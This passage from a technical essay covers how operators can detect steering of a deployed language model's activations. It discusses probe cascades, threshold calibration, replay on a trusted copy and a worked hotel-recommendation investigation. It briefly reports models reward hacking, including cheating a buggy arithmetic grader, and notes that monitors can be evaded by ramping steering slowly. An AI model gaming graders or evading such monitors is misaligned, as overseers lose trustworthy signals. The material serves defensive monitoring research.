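*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) uses such a distance to monitor AI agents, but computes it from records of their work rather than from activations. The method turns about 15 measurements, such as response time, cost and user feedback, into five scores. It compares each score with its recent average and also computes the joint distance of all five from their usual pattern. In simulations of agents drifting from their goals, the false-positive rate was 4.5% with fixed limits on each measurement, 3.1% with the joint distance alone, and 0.9% with the full method. The full method also raised the alarm after 5.6 seconds instead of 12.3.

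Those rates are for simulated failures. When Shukla set the full method to catch 95% of anomalies across all the kinds tested, it flagged 7.5% of normal events, which is far too many for detecting something as rare as steering. Someone could also evade a comparison with a moving average by increasing the steering strength slowly enough that the average shifts too.

### Cheap checks first

Replay, trained readers and tests with new evidence cost too much to run on every request. A cascade runs a cheap score on all traffic and sends only the suspicious requests to more expensive checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes one with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on a probe's score p:

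| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| p ≤ τ₁ | Accept |
| τ₁ < p < τ₂ | Ask a language model |
| p ≥ τ₂ | Flag |

This cascade made fewer serious errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. To find out where a belief came from, the operator should remove the upper threshold and investigate every high score, because even a very high score doesn't show what caused it.

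Probes suit the first stage because they require little computation. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports some overhead from serving a probe developed by Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output by 4.8% when it shared a GPU with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own. Sharing also raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

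Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 it received. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so 0.05% isn't a false-positive rate. The cascade used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier system that ran a text classifier on everything. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to break the cascade and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

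A cascade can't catch steered requests that its first stage misses, because the later checks only examine what the first stage flags. In the example with a million requests, a first stage that catches 95% of the steered requests misses five. Random checks are unlikely to find them. If the operator replayed 10,000 of the unflagged requests, there would be only about a 5% chance of including any of the five. To measure how many steered requests the first stage misses, the operator has to replay copies of real requests, add known vectors to the model's activations, and count how many the first stage catches.

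### Setting thresholds on held-out traffic

Operators set the monitor's thresholds using requests they didn't train it on. They should count false alarms per conversation, because a long conversation gives the monitor many chances to raise one. If ordinary conversations have 20 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of those conversations will have at least one.

Reflection AI calibrated its probe, which is meant to detect misuse of the model for hacking, in two steps. The researchers first chose separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses, because ordinary scores differ between them. They then shifted both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the test data, it flagged 5.4%.

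The same thresholds gave very different flag rates on other traffic. The probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless single questions about cybersecurity. At a stricter setting meant to flag 1%, the rates were 0.09% and 2.0%, more than a 20-fold difference. An operator would need to check the thresholds separately on each major kind of traffic.

Operators need to calibrate the later stages of a cascade on requests that the first stage has flagged. In the example with shared errors, B flags 1% of all ordinary requests, but 50% of those that A flags. An operator who calibrated B on a random sample of requests would underestimate its false alarm rate in the cascade by a factor of 50.

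A model update can disrupt several internal scores at once. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that activation monitors are tied to the geometry of one checkpoint, a saved version of the model. After an update, the operator should therefore remeasure how often the alarms go off together, as well as how often each goes off alone.

### Whether internal signals add anything

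An internal signal can predict failures well and still add nothing to what the operator already knows. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors on two self-driving models, one that maps lanes and one that plans the car's path. Monitors that read the models' internal features predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.780 for the mapping model and 0.868 for the planner. A monitor that used only the mapping model's output did better, at 0.825, as did one that used the planner's output, the car's motion and the driving command, at 0.924.

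Adding the internal features to the mapping monitor changed its AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Stacking the two monitors' scores instead raised it by 0.007, also within the margin of error. Combining the signals didn't measurably improve monitoring of the planner either, even for failures such as passing too close to another vehicle, which depend on information the output monitor didn't have.

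The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a similar result from a small experiment. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to cheat at arithmetic by copying a number from the prompt, which the grader accepted because of a planted bug. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but simple checks of the output worked just as well.

Internal signals seem to help more when the misbehaviour is less obvious. Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3. But the probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, while the text monitor had only written instructions, so the probe's lead may come partly from this training rather than from access to activations. On single questions, text monitors did better at low false-positive rates.

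Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) makes a stronger case for reading activations. Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without doing what the task was meant to reward, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers used a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations associated with cheating. Their probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning missed. Goodfire regards judging outputs with a second language model as slow and prohibitively expensive at scale.

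False alarms matter much less in these tests because reward hacking is so common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 95 is right 99% of the time. A probe that detects reward hacking well may therefore still be too imprecise to detect something as rare as steering.

Anthropic expects internal monitoring to become more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that models' outputs and written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations.

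Lindsey's concern is misaligned behaviour, but if written reasoning becomes less informative, operators assessing provenance will also have to rely more on signals from activations, which are likely to share errors. Serving records would then be even more valuable as a separate source.

### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a language model as a travel assistant. It keeps full serving records, along with the activations for any conversation that sets off an alarm. A user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and the assistant recommends the Miramar, which is neither the cheapest nor the closest. The anomaly score at layer 20 crosses its threshold. The probability of steering is still below 1%, and no explanation has been ruled out, since an odd phrase in the request could have raised the score.

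The operator checks the steering log first because doing so takes almost no effort. If the log lists a vector for the request, the operator replays the conversation with that vector applied. If the replayed activations match the original ones to within rounding error, no further intervention is needed to explain them. If the log lists no vector, the company's own steering settings are not the cause, but someone could have bypassed them.

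The operator replays the recorded tokens through a trusted copy of the model without steering. If the activations match to within rounding error at every recorded layer, nobody added a noticeable vector at those layers and tokens. The anomaly then came from the text or from parameters that both copies share. The recommendation could still come from the prompt, pretraining or a later change present in both copies.

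If the activations instead differ from layer 20 onwards, and the difference at layer 20 is the same vector at every token, unusual text can't explain it. Someone either added a vector or changed a constant in that layer. A hash of the parameters in the server's memory can distinguish the two. A hash of the file on disk isn't enough, because someone could have changed the parameters after the server loaded them.

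Replay could remove most of the false alarms. Out of a million requests, the score flags 95 steered and 9,999 ordinary ones. If replay detected 95% of the flagged steered requests and wrongly reported a vector in 1 of every 1,000 flagged ordinary ones, about 90 steered and 10 ordinary requests would remain, so a positive result would be right about 90% of the time. These error rates are assumptions, but replay errors should come mainly from hardware and software differences, which have little to do with the topics that trigger the score's false alarms.

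The operator reruns the request several times without the vector to check whether it caused the recommendation. If the assistant recommends the Miramar just as often, the vector wasn't needed for this answer.

If replay finds no difference, the operator uses a probe to estimate whether the answer came from the prompt or from memory. The operator uses the result only to decide what to test next, because repetition can make such probes wrongly indicate use of the prompt. If the probe points to the prompt, the operator deletes the passages that mention the Miramar and runs the request again. If the recommendation disappears, memory alone can't explain it, but if it stays, the passages weren't necessary.

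If the probe points to memory, the operator gives the same request to earlier versions of the model, going back to the original pretrained one. If the recommendation first appears after a particular round of fine-tuning, the operator should examine that round's training data.

If replay found a vector, the operator gives the difference between the two runs to a trained reader, which might describe it as luxury travel or name the hotel. If replay found no vector, the operator gives the reader the flagged activation instead. If the reader then mentions advertising, the operator has a reason to search the retrieved documents for promotional text. Neither description rules anything out, so the operator should check it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. For example, the operator could add the vector to unrelated requests and see whether it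 makes the assistant bring up the hotel.

**New evidence on a copy.** Finally, the operator copies the session and adds several reports that the Miramar has closed for building work. A second copy receives a neutral passage of the same length. The operator runs both copies on the original server and on a trusted one:

| Response to the reports | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
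| Only the original server still recommends the Miramar | The conversation and stored cache as the full explanation, since both servers have them | An active vector or changed parameters on the original server |
| Neither server still recommends it | Anything strong enough to resist this evidence | A one-time vector, a weak active vector, or an ordinary belief |
| Both servers still recommend it | An active vector on the original server as the only reason for the resistance | An instruction in the prompt, a strong prior, traces in the cache, or a belief in the shared parameters |

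If the neutral passage changes the recommendation as much as the reports do, the operator can't attribute the change to the evidence.

The operator shouldn't treat each result as independent evidence. The anomaly score, source probe and reader all use the same activations, so something unusual in the text could cause errors in all three. The steering log and the recorded activations come from the original server, so anyone who fully controlled it could falsify both.

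This procedure is a design whose parts researchers have tested separately, often on different models. Similar gaps in testing are common in research on monitoring. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources and found none that covered an entire production system. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use.

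A joint test could take ordinary requests, apply steering vectors while the model answers some, insert misleading documents into others, and run a third group on models with planted facts. Investigators who didn't know which requests were which would then follow the whole procedure and name the source of each answer. Their results would show how often the checks fail together, which nobody can calculate from each check's separate error rate.
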